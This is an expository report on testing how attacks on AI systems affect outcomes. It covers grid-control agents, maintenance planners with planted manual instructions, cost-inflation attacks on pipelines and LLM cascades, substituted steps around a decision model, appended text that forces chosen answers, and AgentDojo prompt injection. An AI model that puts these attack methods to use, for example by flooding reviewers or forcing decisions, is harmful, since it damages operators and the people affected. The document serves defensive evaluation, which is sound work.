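Few published studies appear to follow both a model's error and the outcome through the same attack until both have recovered. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) comes fairly close. It tested an agent that had learned by trial and error to relieve overloaded power lines on a simulated 14-node electricity grid. Each step represented five minutes, and a run could last up to 28 days.

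The tests disturbed the measurements the agent received but left the grid itself unchanged. They used random sensor faults, a constant attack that altered every measurement by up to 10% at every step, and an attacker that had learned when and how to interfere. The agent kept more than 90% of its reward, the score it was trained to maximise, in nearly all tests with random faults and the constant attack. Under the learned attacker, both the reward and the time before the grid failed fell below 30% of normal.

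For each run, they tracked the reward and how closely the grid's state resembled that of an undisturbed run. Under the learned attacker, the reward took an average of 518 steps (43 hours) to climb from its lowest point to its next high point, while the grid's state took 1,057 steps (88 hours). The state reached its lowest point sooner, after 169 steps instead of 424. If both began to decline at the same time, the state recovered about 284 steps after the reward, so a test based on the reward alone would have stopped about a day too early. But with random faults, the grid's state recovered sooner than the reward, so the order is not a general rule.

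Individual runs also show that a small disturbance can last longer than a large one. In one example, the grid's state returned to normal about 20 steps after a large change, but took 200 steps after a smaller one.

These averages are hard to interpret as recovery times. The high point is the best reward after the lowest point, whether or not it matches the undisturbed run. In a noisy series, chance partly determines where the best and worst values fall. That may be why the average degradation time fell from 479 steps to 431 even though the probability of a new random fault rose from 20% to 100% per step. The constant attack also never stopped, so the agent was recovering while still under attack. Runs that end in a blackout have no recovery to time, which matters most for the learned attacker.

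The study's design is still useful to evaluators because it compares each disturbed run with an undisturbed one and covers the grid as well as the agent. To test for lasting damage, an evaluator could end the attack halfway through each run and keep recording. The evaluator should then track the agent's wrong actions over time as a third series, since Tjhay and colleagues report these only as a rate per 1,000 steps.

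Other studies measure the outcome but don't follow it in this way. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026), false vehicle reports raised the average wait at traffic lights from 5.3 to 15.3 seconds, and almost all of the extra delay fell on drivers from other directions. Measuring lasting damage would start with the queue those drivers are in when the false reports stop.

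Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Chameleon*, measured both a repaired component and the outcome, but at the end of a mission rather than over time. When a robotic vehicle's software is attacked, their system replaces the compromised part with a machine-learning imitation. The imitations matched the original parts closely (an average *R*² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match). Attacked vehicles finished an average of 7.8 m from their intended positions, compared with 48.2 m under an earlier method that replaced the part with fixed default values. Missions without an attack ended 5.4 m off, so most of the 7.8 m was not caused by the attack. The attack exploited a memory error in ordinary code, not a weakness in a model.

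None of these studies covers fraud, hospital triage or an industrial plant, so a lag measured in simulation, such as 45 or 77 days, may not hold in those fields.

### How the choice of measure changes the result

More general research on resilience curves has mostly covered disturbances other than attacks. It still helps in choosing measures, because a queue of aircraft after a storm behaves much like a queue of cases after an attack.

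The area of lost performance, the most obvious summary, does not show the shape of the curve. *RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025), which presents a software tool for calculating many resilience measures from one performance series, points out that a deep, short drop can have the same area as a shallow, long one. Losing 80% of performance for one day and losing 2% for 40 days both come to 80 percentage-point days. A hospital might easily cope with the 2% loss but be unable to cope with the 80% loss. The evaluator should therefore report the lowest point and the duration along with the area.

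The tool's demonstration used four classifiers that identify gases in a pipeline as the sensors gradually wear out. One was trained once and never updated. Its accuracy stayed below 80% and fell over time, yet it received the highest score for "antifragility", which is meant to show that a system copes better with each new disruption. It ranked first with two different methods of deciding where a drop in performance begins and ends. For a classifier that kept learning, changing the method reduced the number of drops to one, so the tool could no longer calculate the score. Anyone using such a score should also publish the performance curve it came from.

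In *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026) tried to remove the analyst's judgement from this step by training classifiers to label each moment of a series as normal, degrading or recovering. The training data came from simulated wireless networks in which up to three of four transmitters failed for 20 or 40 seconds. They then tested the classifiers on a simulated airport, where a storm reduced runway capacity and aircraft kept queuing after the weather cleared.

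On the airport data, the two best classifiers estimated the area of lost performance to within 1.7% on average, but were off by 6% to 8% on the duration of the disruption. They detected the start of the disruption late, while the queue was still short, so they missed several time steps but little of the loss. For the same reason, the lag between two recovery times is probably less reliable than the share of damage that falls between them. If the evaluator in the backlog example ignored the last 50 cases when judging recovery, the lag would shrink from 45 days to 40, but the evaluator would miss only 100 of the 11,250 case-days.

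Strzoda and colleagues describe their method as independent of the type of threat, but they tested it only on equipment failures and storms. Each simulated disruption also happened just once and ended in a full return to normal. An evaluator running an attack test knows when the attack started and stopped, so the method would be more useful for investigating a real incident when nobody knows the dates.

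### Repeated attacks

An attacker who sees that a system needs 50 days to recover has a reason to attack again before then. *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns* (Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues, 2019) argued early on that defenders should prepare for campaigns, in which many hostile inputs arrive over time, instead of trying to catch each input separately.

If the same attack on the review office happens again from day 31 to day 35, the backlog starts at 200, peaks at 650 and clears on day 100. The total for both attacks is 32,500 case-days. The second attack adds 21,250 of them, almost twice as many as the first. Testing one attack and doubling the result would give only 22,500.

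If the attacker returns every 30 days, the office receives an average of 107 cases a day but can handle only 100. The backlog grows by 200 cases each cycle and never clears, even though the model works normally on 25 days out of 30. The backlog keeps growing whenever attacks are less than 50 days apart, so the outcome recovery time after one attack also indicates how often the system can be attacked without falling further behind.

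Tavori and colleagues found a similar build-up of costs in cloud services. They tripled the traffic to a small web application whose database was slow to add capacity. Repeated requests made the delays much worse for nearly 20 minutes, and the database was left with about 20% more capacity than it needed. The owner might keep paying for this excess for hours or days because of the provider's rules for reducing capacity. They warn that an attacker could cause the same problems with bursts of only a few seconds. If each burst comes before the system has reduced its capacity, the bill never returns to normal. They measured an increase in ordinary traffic and did not test a machine-learning model, but a model that runs as a cloud service could face the same problem.

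A test of a campaign should vary the time between attacks as well as their strength. The control run for the second attack is a run with only the first, because comparing against a run with no attacks would count damage left over from the first attack as damage from the second.

Responses to a campaign can cause damage too. Echauz and colleagues give a simplified mathematical example in which a second detector reverses the main detector's decision whenever an input looks difficult. In ordinary conditions, this lowers accuracy from 93% to 79%. Reversing some decisions can help during a campaign, when difficult inputs are much more common, but an operator who leaves such a rule in place afterwards would extend the damage. In *DURA-CPS* (2025), which simulated vehicles at an intersection, sharp and uncomfortable braking was most frequent when the system made an emergency stop or reacted to a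 false obstacle. The evaluator should count such damage as part of the attacked run until the operator has switched off the emergency measures.

### Moving baselines and late labels

Over a long observation period, the outcome would have changed even without an attack. Suppose a bank is losing $50,000 a week to fraud just before an attack, and this figure would rise by $2,000 every week without one. Ten weeks later, the bank loses $70,000 a week even if it has fully recovered. Compared with the level before the attack, it still seems to be suffering $20,000 a week of damage, and by that standard it will never recover. If ordinary losses were falling instead, the bank would seem to recover before it had.

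In a simulator, a control run as long as the attacked run separates the attack's effects from a background trend, because the trend appears in both runs. After a real incident there is no control run, so the investigator has to estimate one, for instance from branches that nobody attacked or from the same months in earlier years. The estimate becomes less certain with time, which limits how long an investigator can attribute small differences to the attack.

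The model recovery time can also be hard to observe because the correct answers often arrive late. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains. If complaints take 30 days, a chart of errors by complaint date will show the failures of days 1 to 5 on days 31 to 35, when the model has been working normally for almost a month. The evaluator should plot errors by decision date and mark recent days as provisional.

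*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this delay from a worse problem, in which the model's decisions determine which correct answers arrive. A delay unrelated to the model's decision or the correct answer only makes the measured error out of date, but selective arrival biases it, and waiting longer does not help. Blocking a payment can prevent the correct answer from arriving, so an attack that makes the model block honest customers could leave few errors in the records.

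Late labels also delay the response. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 as the data gradually changed. With immediate labels, an alarm went off soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, the alarm lagged by several steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off during the simulation. If labels took that long, a five-day attack would end well before anyone saw an error.

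Until the correct answers arrive, some operators estimate performance from the model's own confidence. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), these estimates are typically too high when the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. An attack that makes the model confidently wrong would probably inflate them too, and could make the model appear to have recovered while the attack was still going on. In a planned test the evaluator knows the correct answers from the start, so it's worth calculating the model recovery time twice, once from those answers and once from the information the operator would have had. The difference shows how long the operator would have misjudged the model's condition in a real attack.

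## Testing review, escalation and processing capacity

The reviewers in the backlog example handled every case correctly but late. In a real system, an attacked case may never reach a reviewer, or the reviewer may approve it. The evaluator should therefore measure separately how many attacked cases go to review, how many the reviewers open in time, and how many of those they correct.

Suppose an attacker disguises 100 fraudulent payments and 60 of them still raise an alert. If analysts open 80% of alerts before they expire and refuse 90% of the frauds they open, they stop about 43 (60 × 0.8 × 0.9). Even if they refused every fraud they opened, they would stop only 48. Lowering the alert threshold so that 90 of the frauds raise an alert would let them stop about 65, provided they still opened 80% of alerts. They would probably open a smaller share, because the lower threshold would also flag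 more honest payments.

### Whether attacked cases reach review

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tests a review stage in a system that schedules engine maintenance. One model reads sensor data and predicts how many cycles of use an engine has left. A language model, the planner, reads this prediction and passages from repair manuals, then orders immediate maintenance, an inspection or nothing. The attacker can make small changes to the sensor data, plant false instructions in the manuals, or do both.

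ConfGuard adds two automatic checks. An engine's remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use, so the history check sends a case to a person if the prediction is too far from what the engine's earlier predictions imply. The decision check compares the planner's order with the one a fixed rule gives for the same prediction. If they differ, the planner gets one more try before the case goes to a person.

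The researchers compared the history check with other defences on simulated jet-engine data. The table gives the share of sensor readings from healthy engines for which an attack could trigger immediate maintenance.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack on one reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – |
| Training on attacked data | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Detector of unusual sensor data | 0% | 50.4% |
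| History check | 0.6% | 4.6% |

A test with only the fixed attack would have favoured the detector of unusual data. But the 4.6% for the history check also depends on the attacker changing only one reading. An attacker can instead lower the predictions gradually, so that the check accepts each one and uses it to judge the next. This attack succeeded on 63.8% of healthy readings, and the check caught none of the attacked engines before a harmful order. The 63.8% is an upper limit because the researchers gave this attacker idealised powers. Even so, tests of a check that uses accepted cases to judge later ones should let the attacker act repeatedly.

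### When a check makes the damage worse

The decision check works out the right order from the sensor data, so it enforces the wrong order if an attacker has changed that data. Under a sensor attack, a planner with the rule in its prompt gave a harmful order in 54% of the cases where one was possible. Adding only the decision check raised the rate to 88%. In 102 of 300 cases, the planner had cautiously chosen an inspection, but the check rejected that choice and the retry produced the order the attacker wanted. With both checks, the rate was 12%.

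The retry is still useful when there is no attack, where it reduced the share of decisions the system escalated from 46% to 8%. But when the attacker made failing engines look healthy while staying within the limits of the history check, the retry raised the system's cost per decision from $205 to $840. A single test of the whole review stage, with every step switched on, would not have revealed which step caused the loss.

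### What each decision cost

Arunkumar and colleagues set the cost of unnecessary maintenance at $200, a missed failure at $50,000 and an escalation at $45, which covers half an hour of a maintenance planner's time. They assigned no cost to inspections.

| Condition | System | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | ConfGuard | $6.90 |
| Text and sensor attack combined | ConfGuard | $55 |
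| Text and sensor attack combined | Planner with a defended prompt | $587 |
| Text and sensor attack combined | Undefended planner | $1,065 |
| Sensor attack alone | Undefended planner | $0 |
| Attack that forces escalation | ConfGuard | $43 |

Escalation accounts for $3.60 of the $6.90, and the rest is the cost of unnecessary maintenance that the fixed rule triggers. These cases came from engines that were already wearing out. Across all the test data, the history check escalated only 2.7% of readings, so a whole fleet would probably cost less per decision.

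Under the combined attack, the defended prompt gave harmful orders more often than the undefended planner (67% against 52%) but cost about half as much, because a missed failure costs 250 times as much as unnecessary maintenance. With 300 decisions per condition, one missed failure adds $167 to the average cost per decision, so the costs imply about six missed failures for the undefended planner, three for the defended prompt and none for ConfGuard. By the earlier bound for zero failures, none in 300 is consistent with a true rate of 1%, which would add $500 per decision. ConfGuard very likely does better than the undefended planner, but its average cost of $55 is not a precise estimate.

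A simpler explanation for the $0 is that the undefended planner gave the same order in all 300 cases without an attack, and the cost model treated that order as a free inspection. The planner did not use the predicted remaining life, so an attack on that prediction could not change the order.

Always inspecting was the wrong decision in 68% of the unattacked cases, so the fixed rule called for an inspection in the other 32%. At $45 per inspection, the undefended planner would cost $45 per decision without an attack and ConfGuard about $21. The undefended planner is cheaper only if an inspection costs less than about $10. The researchers acknowledge that free inspections favour a planner that always inspects. The fixed-decision run from the forecast tests is also useful here, because if always taking the same action is cheapest, either the model isn't worth running or the cost model leaves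 something out.

### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker who can't change decisions can still deliberately trigger the checks that send them to human reviewers. Altering the sensor data to do this sent 96.1% of decisions to reviewers, at a cost of $43 each. That was less than the $55 under the combined attack, but the system was doing almost no useful work.

The $43 figure also holds only if a reviewer is always free to take the case. At half an hour per escalation, a plant that makes 1,000 decisions a day normally needs 40 hours of review a day, but would need 480 under this attack. If its staff could provide 80 hours, about 800 cases a day would go unreviewed. If one in 1,000 of those cases ended in a $50,000 failure, these failures alone would cost an average of $40 per decision.

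Arunkumar and colleagues did not test what happens when reviewers run out of time. They say any deployment needs a limit on escalations and a rule for what to do once reviewers reach capacity. They also say the attack is easy to notice because the escalation rate jumps, but they did not build or test an alarm for it.

A flood of cases can also make reviewers less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that escalating fewer routine cases kept review effective for longer, although a large enough flood still made it ineffective. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, the time spent on each case and how often reviewers overrule the system. It also recommends adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. In an attack test, the evaluator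 should add known errors at several loads, because the catch rate under a light load is a poor guide to the catch rate during a flood.

### Attacks on computing work and delay

Computers have limited capacity too. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked pipelines in which one model's output determines how much work the others do. In a traffic-monitoring pipeline, for example, a detector finds people and cars in each image, then sends every person to a face-recognition model and every car to a number-plate reader. The attacker identifies which path requires the most computation, then changes the image slightly so that the detector reports hundreds of false objects and sends them down that path.

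Across five pipelines, the attack increased computing work 329- to 2,408-fold and processing time 2- to 419-fold. Existing attacks aimed only at the detector increased the work at most 117-fold. In a smart-home pipeline, the work rose 870-fold but processing time only doubled, because a language model already accounted for most of it. An operator who monitored only delay could easily miss the attack until they received a higher computing bill.

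The worst target also depended on the measure. In traffic monitoring, false cars multiplied the work by 983 and the delay by 87, while false people multiplied the work by 336 and the delay by 305. False cars are therefore the greater concern for an operator who pays for computing, and false people for one with strict deadlines.

These five pipelines used untrained models, so the multipliers are poor estimates for a working system. Li and colleagues also built a traffic pipeline from trained models and ran ten images through it.

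| Condition | Images per second | Plate-reader runs | Detections dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, with batching and limited queues | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |

Limited queues restored much of the speed by discarding about 97% of the detections. Li and colleagues conclude that such a system would fail to record 96% of the vehicles passing its sensors, but the test doesn't quite show this. Every image in it was attacked, and the clean run had only six detections for the plate reader, so nearly all the detections the queues dropped were false. Some real cars would surely be lost as well, but finding out how many would require mixing attacked and ordinary images and counting the real cars recorded.

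In tests without limited queues, one attacked image in 100 cut the processing speed from 0.66 to 0.32 images per second. With a filter trained to spot attacked images, the speed averaged 0.52 over five runs, but no run was close to that average. The filter caught the attacked image in three runs, where the speed stayed near 0.67, and missed it in the other two, where the speed fell to 0.30.

### Cascades of small and large language models

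A cascade saves money by sending each query to a small language model first. A decision module then judges the answer and either returns it or escalates the query to a larger, more expensive model. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked such systems by adding text to the end of the query. Part of the text makes the small model answer wrongly, and the rest influences whether the decision module escalates. The attacker can choose what share of the wrong answers to escalate, and so whether to target accuracy or cost.

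The table shows results for classifying headlines. Cost is in the study's own units, based on the amount of text processed, and the last column is cost divided by accuracy.

| Condition | Accuracy | Cost per query | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78% | 13.4 | 17 |
| Attack, aiming to escalate no wrong answers | 23% | 7.3 | 32 |
| Attack, aiming to escalate 20% of them | 41% | 14.6 | 36 |
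| Attack, aiming to escalate all of them | 63% | 22.5 | 36 |

Evaluators should report accuracy and cost side by side, because cost alone or cost per correct answer can hide an attack's effects. Judged only by cost, the attack in the second row looks like a 46% saving. The attack in the third row nearly halves accuracy but raises cost by only 9%, which an operator could mistake for ordinary variation. The last two attacks have the same cost per correct answer, but one gives users far more wrong answers and the other leaves the operator with a much larger bill.

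The decision module was the weak point. In another test of an attack on accuracy, its share of correct decisions fell from 86.5% to 18%, and the cascade's accuracy fell from 78% to 21%. The larger model alone still answered 63% of the attacked queries correctly, so most of the loss came from the cascade not using it.

Sun and colleagues also tried filters that remove suspicious text. At its strongest setting, one filter stopped 79% of the attacks but also interfered with 45.5% of ordinary queries. A gentler one stopped about a quarter of the attacks and interfered with 6.5% of ordinary queries. The comparison doesn't include the filtered cascade's accuracy or cost without an attack, so an operator can't tell how either filter would affect normal operation.

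Some systems use a router, which picks a model before any model has answered. *RerouteGuard* (2026) reports that attacks designed to send queries to the expensive model succeeded close to 90% of the time on some routers. The attacks raised benchmark scores because the expensive model gave better answers, so a test that measured only accuracy would have shown an improvement. Attackers may also profit from choosing who handles a case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes an attack that sends extra work to one chosen expert, who could earn money from it.

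### How people perform when the AI's advice gets worse

Human reviewers often see the model's recommendation, so an attack on the model can mislead them too. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Shaoshan Liu (2026) proposes a stress test for this. The evaluator measures how well people perform, lowers the quality of the AI's advice, and measures again. Liu tried the method on data from five published experiments with 1,074 participants.

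In the chess experiment, people chose moves in 30 trials with advice from an AI. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after trial 20. This group's final moves were good in 69.6% of trials 11 to 20, 20.8% of the next five and 32.8% of the last five. The group therefore kept 30% and then 47% of its earlier performance, an average of 38.5%. Liu calculated individual recovery for the 48 people whose earlier play was good enough, and only four of them (8.3%) got back to 90% of their own earlier level. The moves the group picked before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop in quality.

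Harmful advice doesn't account for all of this drop, because even someone who ignored the AI from trial 21 onwards would have lost the benefit of its earlier good advice. Comparing people's answers before and after they see wrong advice on the same case is more informative. In an art task, seeing wrong advice cut the share of correct answers from 51.2% to 34.0%. Among professionals judging skin conditions, the share fell from 51.0% to 43.9%.

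People can also do well on such a test by distrusting all advice. In the art task, those who coped better with wrong advice tended to do worse when the AI was right (correlation −0.419), so Liu recommends also reporting performance with good advice. Training may help less than it seems to. In one experiment, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance, but they did no better when the advice was wrong.

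None of these experiments involved an attacker. The experimenters decided how unreliable the AI would be, and in the chess experiment the change was large enough for people to notice. A real attacker could leave most of the advice correct and falsify it only in the most valuable cases, so reviewers would have little reason to be suspicious. However, the chess players had only ten trials to adapt, and a professional reviewer may have other evidence to check. An evaluator can simulate a real attack more closely by showing reviewers the recommendations that the attacked model actually produces, mixed with its usual ones.

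### The order of tests

There is little point in overloading reviewers before checking that attacked cases reach them. The tests below start with the system's normal cost and leave the heaviest loads until late. Every test should use the same prices, including those for inspections and waiting.

| Order | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the system without an attack, with review on and off, and add an arm that always takes the same action | Review corrects few errors for its cost, or the fixed action is cheapest |
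| 2 | Let an adaptive attacker try repeatedly, and count the attacked cases that reach review | Harmful decisions go through while the escalation rate looks normal |
| 3 | Give reviewers known errors and correct cases, and record their answers before and after they see the model's advice | They accept errors they had avoided on their own, or reject good advice |
| 4 | Switch each retry and fallback rule on and off during the attack | A step replaces a safe decision with a harmful one |
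| 5 | Attack accuracy, computing cost and delay, and record all three each time | One measure improves or stays flat while another gets much worse |
| 6 | Add false alerts in steps until review reaches its limit | Cases expire or disappear, reviewers spend less time on each, or more known errors get through |
| 7 | Stop the flood and keep measuring | Old cases still wait, or reviewers still reject good advice, after the model has recovered |

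## Testing pipelines that contain language models

In the payment and maintenance systems described earlier, each model always answers the same question, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. When a language model prepares cases for another model, it may write the question as well as summarise the evidence. An attack on this preparation can change the final decision by altering the question, even if the second model answers the altered question correctly.

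Some language models act directly by calling tools that send email, delete files or move money. Their written answers can look fine even when these actions have done damage, so the evaluator has to check the mailboxes, files and bank accounts for changes.

### A decision service and the steps around it

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, returns only a choice from a list, a score or the probability that a statement is true. A program sends it some facts and a question and acts on the answer, for example by approving a request when the probability of "yes" is above 0.5. OpenAI's Decisions API works in much the same way.

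Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, tested what happens when the steps around Jev go wrong. One of their examples is a worker who needs a valid credential to operate a machine. One language model extracts the facts from the credential record, another writes the question for Jev, and a third interprets Jev's answer. A fixed rule then grants or refuses permission:

*s* = *E*(*x*), *q* = *Q*(*s*, π), *r* = *J*(*s*, *q*), *e* = *I*(*s*, *q*, *r*), *y* = *F*(*e*, π)

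Here *x* is the original record, π the policy, *s* the extracted facts, *q* the question, *r* Jev's answer, *e* its interpretation and *y* the decision. The attacker controls the output of only one of *E*, *Q* and *I* at a time, and cannot change the record, the policy, Jev or the final rule. The researchers made each substitution with ordinary code, so the tests do not show how an attacker would gain this control.

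Each case had two recorded runs, one clean and one with a single altered step. An attack counted as successful only if the clean decision was right, the attacked decision was the wrong one the attacker wanted, and Jev correctly answered the request it received in each run. This last condition keeps ordinary model errors out of the count.

| Altered step | What changed | Jev's answer fitted its own request | Wrong approvals based on correct answers |
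|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The expiry date moved by up to five days | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Question | It asked whether to withhold permission, but the rule still read "yes" as approval | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Interpretation | It reused Jev's genuine answer from before the record changed | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

In the twelfth question case, Jev answered the altered question incorrectly. Since the rule approves only on a "yes", this error presumably led to the correct refusal. A test of final decisions alone would have counted the case as resistance to the attack, while a test of Jev's answers alone would have counted it as the only failure among the twelve.

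The near-perfect success rates are weak evidence of how often such attacks would work elsewhere, because all the cases are synthetic and the researchers chose ones that a small change could flip. For the facts, they also allowed up to five attempts per target. In a follow-up with 36 cases and six kinds of rule, all three attacks worked every time, but the researchers had built these cases to be flippable too.

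### Checks on the links between steps

The same study compared several checks on the altered runs and on legitimate ones.

| Check | Wrong decisions let through | Legitimate cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the extracted facts with the source | 0 of 6 | 33 of 36 |
| Judge whether the question matches the policy's meaning | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Require that "yes" means approval | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
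| Verify that the answer really came from Jev | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Tie the answer to the current request | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

An auditor who saw only the request and Jev's answer also accepted all twelve outdated answers, because the exchange itself contained no mistake. To tell afterwards which step failed, the evaluator therefore needs a log with the source record and its version, the policy, the question, the answer and the decision.

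The zeros are limited evidence because they come from so few attacks. By the bound for zero failures given earlier, missing none of six attacks is consistent with a check that misses 39% of such attacks, and missing none of twelve is consistent with one that misses 22%. Dong and colleagues also specified the clean test for the question checks after finding a defect in their first version. The comparison with the source rejected three of 36 legitimate cases, and many of the 36 were rewordings of the same records. At that rate, an organisation that checks 10,000 credentials a day would send more than 800 valid ones to review.

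### Valid format, detection and restored operation

Evidence can also deteriorate as it passes through a pipeline, even without an attack. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) gave a language model 60 cases derived from consumer complaints to a US financial regulator. Each case came in four versions: complete, compressed with some detail lost, with parts missing, and with conflicting information added. The model, GLM-5.2, made a decision, audited it, and then handled the escalation in another call, with no human reviewer.

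The study separates valid format, detection and recovery, which a monitoring system could easily merge. An output has a valid format if a program can read it and find every required field. Detection means the audit reports damaged evidence, and recovery means the escalation stage restores successful operation. The last two columns count only outputs in a valid format.

| Evidence | Decisions in valid format | Audits that detected damage | Escalations that recovered |
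|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30 of 59 | – | – |
| Compressed | 51 of 60 | 48 of 48 | 0 of 43 |
| Parts missing | 35 of 60 | 41 of 41 | 0 of 32 |
| Conflicting | 46 of 58 | 52 of 52 | 0 of 37 |

An operator who tracked only format errors would have seen the decision stage improve when compression removed part of the evidence, with readable outputs rising from 51% to 85%. The study doesn't establish why. The model may have less to write down when the evidence is shorter, and there was plenty of room to improve because about half the outputs were unreadable at baseline. The improvement in these cases could also be chance.

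The recovery result is harder to interpret because a stage counted as successful if its output had a valid format and the model itself marked its judgement as valid. All 85 readable outputs on complete evidence met this condition, and none of the 385 on damaged evidence did. Given this perfect split, the score may mostly reflect whether the model noticed the damage. If so, a stage that sensibly declined to decide would count as a failure, and the lack of successes on damaged evidence would partly reflect good behaviour. Rahman acknowledges that nobody independently judged the outputs and that the study did not measure safe deferral. The study also did not test whether retrieving the missing evidence or asking a person would have helped.

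An evaluator could use cases with known answers and count correct decisions, justified refusals and wrong decisions separately. The test should also record whether anyone obtained any missing evidence, and how long it took.

The detection rate would probably not stay perfect against an attacker. Missing passages and contradictions are visible in the text, but a credential with its expiry date moved by five days looks like any other credential.

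### What it costs to change a decision

Someone who files a complaint or submits code usually controls only the text that the model reads as evidence. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven decision models against an attacker with this level of control, using 240 cases from 16 tasks, such as choosing which team should handle a complaint or deciding whether a password-like string in code is a real credential. The attacker added text to the evidence, left everything else unchanged, and used the probabilities the model returned to improve the added text.

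The attack targeted every wrong answer to each case separately, which gave 990 combinations of case and target. The attack success rate is the share of these combinations in which the model returned the targeted answer, counting only cases it got right without an attack. "Full control" is the share of those cases in which the attacker could force each of the wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Attack success rate | Full control | Accuracy under attack |
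|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 31.6% | 20.2% | 39.6% |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 21.9% | 35.0% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 10.8% |
| clef | 95.4% | 69.1% | 37.6% | 8.7% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 78.9% | 58.5% | 8.3% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 88.2% | 77.2% | 1.7% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 0% |

In the last column, a case counts as correct only if no wrong answer could be forced. Clean accuracy predicted these results poorly. Strands-2B and decider-4b had almost the same clean accuracy, but their attack success rates differed by more than 20 points. Full control matters because the answer that benefits the attacker may not be the easiest one to force. On cases with at least five wrong answers, the attacker gained full control over the two Jev versions in only 3 of 210 cases, but over gpt-6-luna in 66 of 103.

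A forced decision cost between 0.2 and 2 cents, depending on the model. The campaign cost $32.27 and forced about 4,100 decisions, so the average was under one cent per forced decision, including the cost of failed attempts. At that price, almost any gain would make an attack worthwhile.

However, the price covers only computing. The attacker could see every option's probability after each query, and the searches used the operator's exact question and list of answers. A customer who learns only which team replied to a complaint would need far more attempts, or might fail altogether. The researchers did not test a search that uses only the chosen answer.

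Both figures also depend on how the program reaches the model. Attacking gpt-6-luna through an ordinary chat interface reduced the success rate from 88.2% to 76.5% and raised the cost per forced decision about sevenfold. Allowing the model to reason at length lowered the rate to 59.9%. Text optimised for the original interface worked on chat in only 28% of attempts, so replaying old attacks after a change of interface would make the system look much safer than it is. A new version also needs its own test. Jev 1.14 resisted 107 attacks that had worked on 1.13, but was vulnerable to 57 that 1.13 had resisted.

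### From changed decisions to outcomes

Birur and colleagues describe the consequences of each wrong answer, such as a complaint that stalls in the wrong queue or a live credential that someone dismisses as a test value, but they do not measure the losses. Every combination counts equally in the headline rate. A task with nine possible answers contributes 120 combinations and one with two answers contributes only 15, so the rate gives more weight to tasks with more possible answers, regardless of the stakes.

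Attack success rate can rank models in the wrong order when some failures cost more than others. Suppose a dismissed credential costs $20,000 and a misrouted complaint costs $10, and an attacker tries 100 of each. A model that fails on 10 credentials and 10 complaints has an attack success rate of 10% and causes a loss of $200,100. A model that fails on two credentials and 90 complaints has a rate of 46% but causes a loss of $40,900.

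Review can also catch a changed decision before it affects the outcome. Under a rule that sends every answer with confidence below 0.85 to review, an attacker could steer at most 4.9% of confident decisions on four of the seven models without triggering review. The share was about one in five on decider-4b and gpt-6-luna, and nearly nine in ten on GLiNER2.5.

But attacks that failed to force an answer still pushed 66% to 91% of confident decisions below the threshold and into the review queue. For the Jev models, the damage would therefore depend mostly on the reviewers, and the test doesn't include any. The added text openly states the answer the attacker wants, so an attentive reviewer would probably notice it. A reviewer with several hundred such cases waiting might miss it, so the load tests in the previous section are needed here too.

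### Scoring agents by what they changed

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. The usual attack hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or an invoice. In AgentDojo, a widely used test environment, an agent works on a user's task in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Achieving the attacker's goal would require another action. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), code checks the accounts after each run to see, for example, whether an email went out or money moved. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request to test whether the agent can do it.

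Version 1.2.1 of the benchmark contains 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. As *SecOPD* (2026) explains, the benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. An agent can complete the user's task and still carry out the attacker's goal, for example by paying the right invoice and also forwarding the user's calendar to a stranger.

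AgentDojo's measure is closer to an outcome than a model's answer is, but it counts a theft of one dollar and a theft of a thousand dollars as one success each. The evaluator should list what the agent sent, deleted, bought or disclosed, to whom and for how much, and compare the list with the control run. Another benchmark, *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), starts every run from a fresh copy of the environment but runs each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

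### Why a low attack rate can mislead

In one set of AgentDojo runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the attacker's goal was met in 47 of 949 attacked runs, or 5%. This figure needs some checks before it can be treated as evidence of resistance to the attacks.

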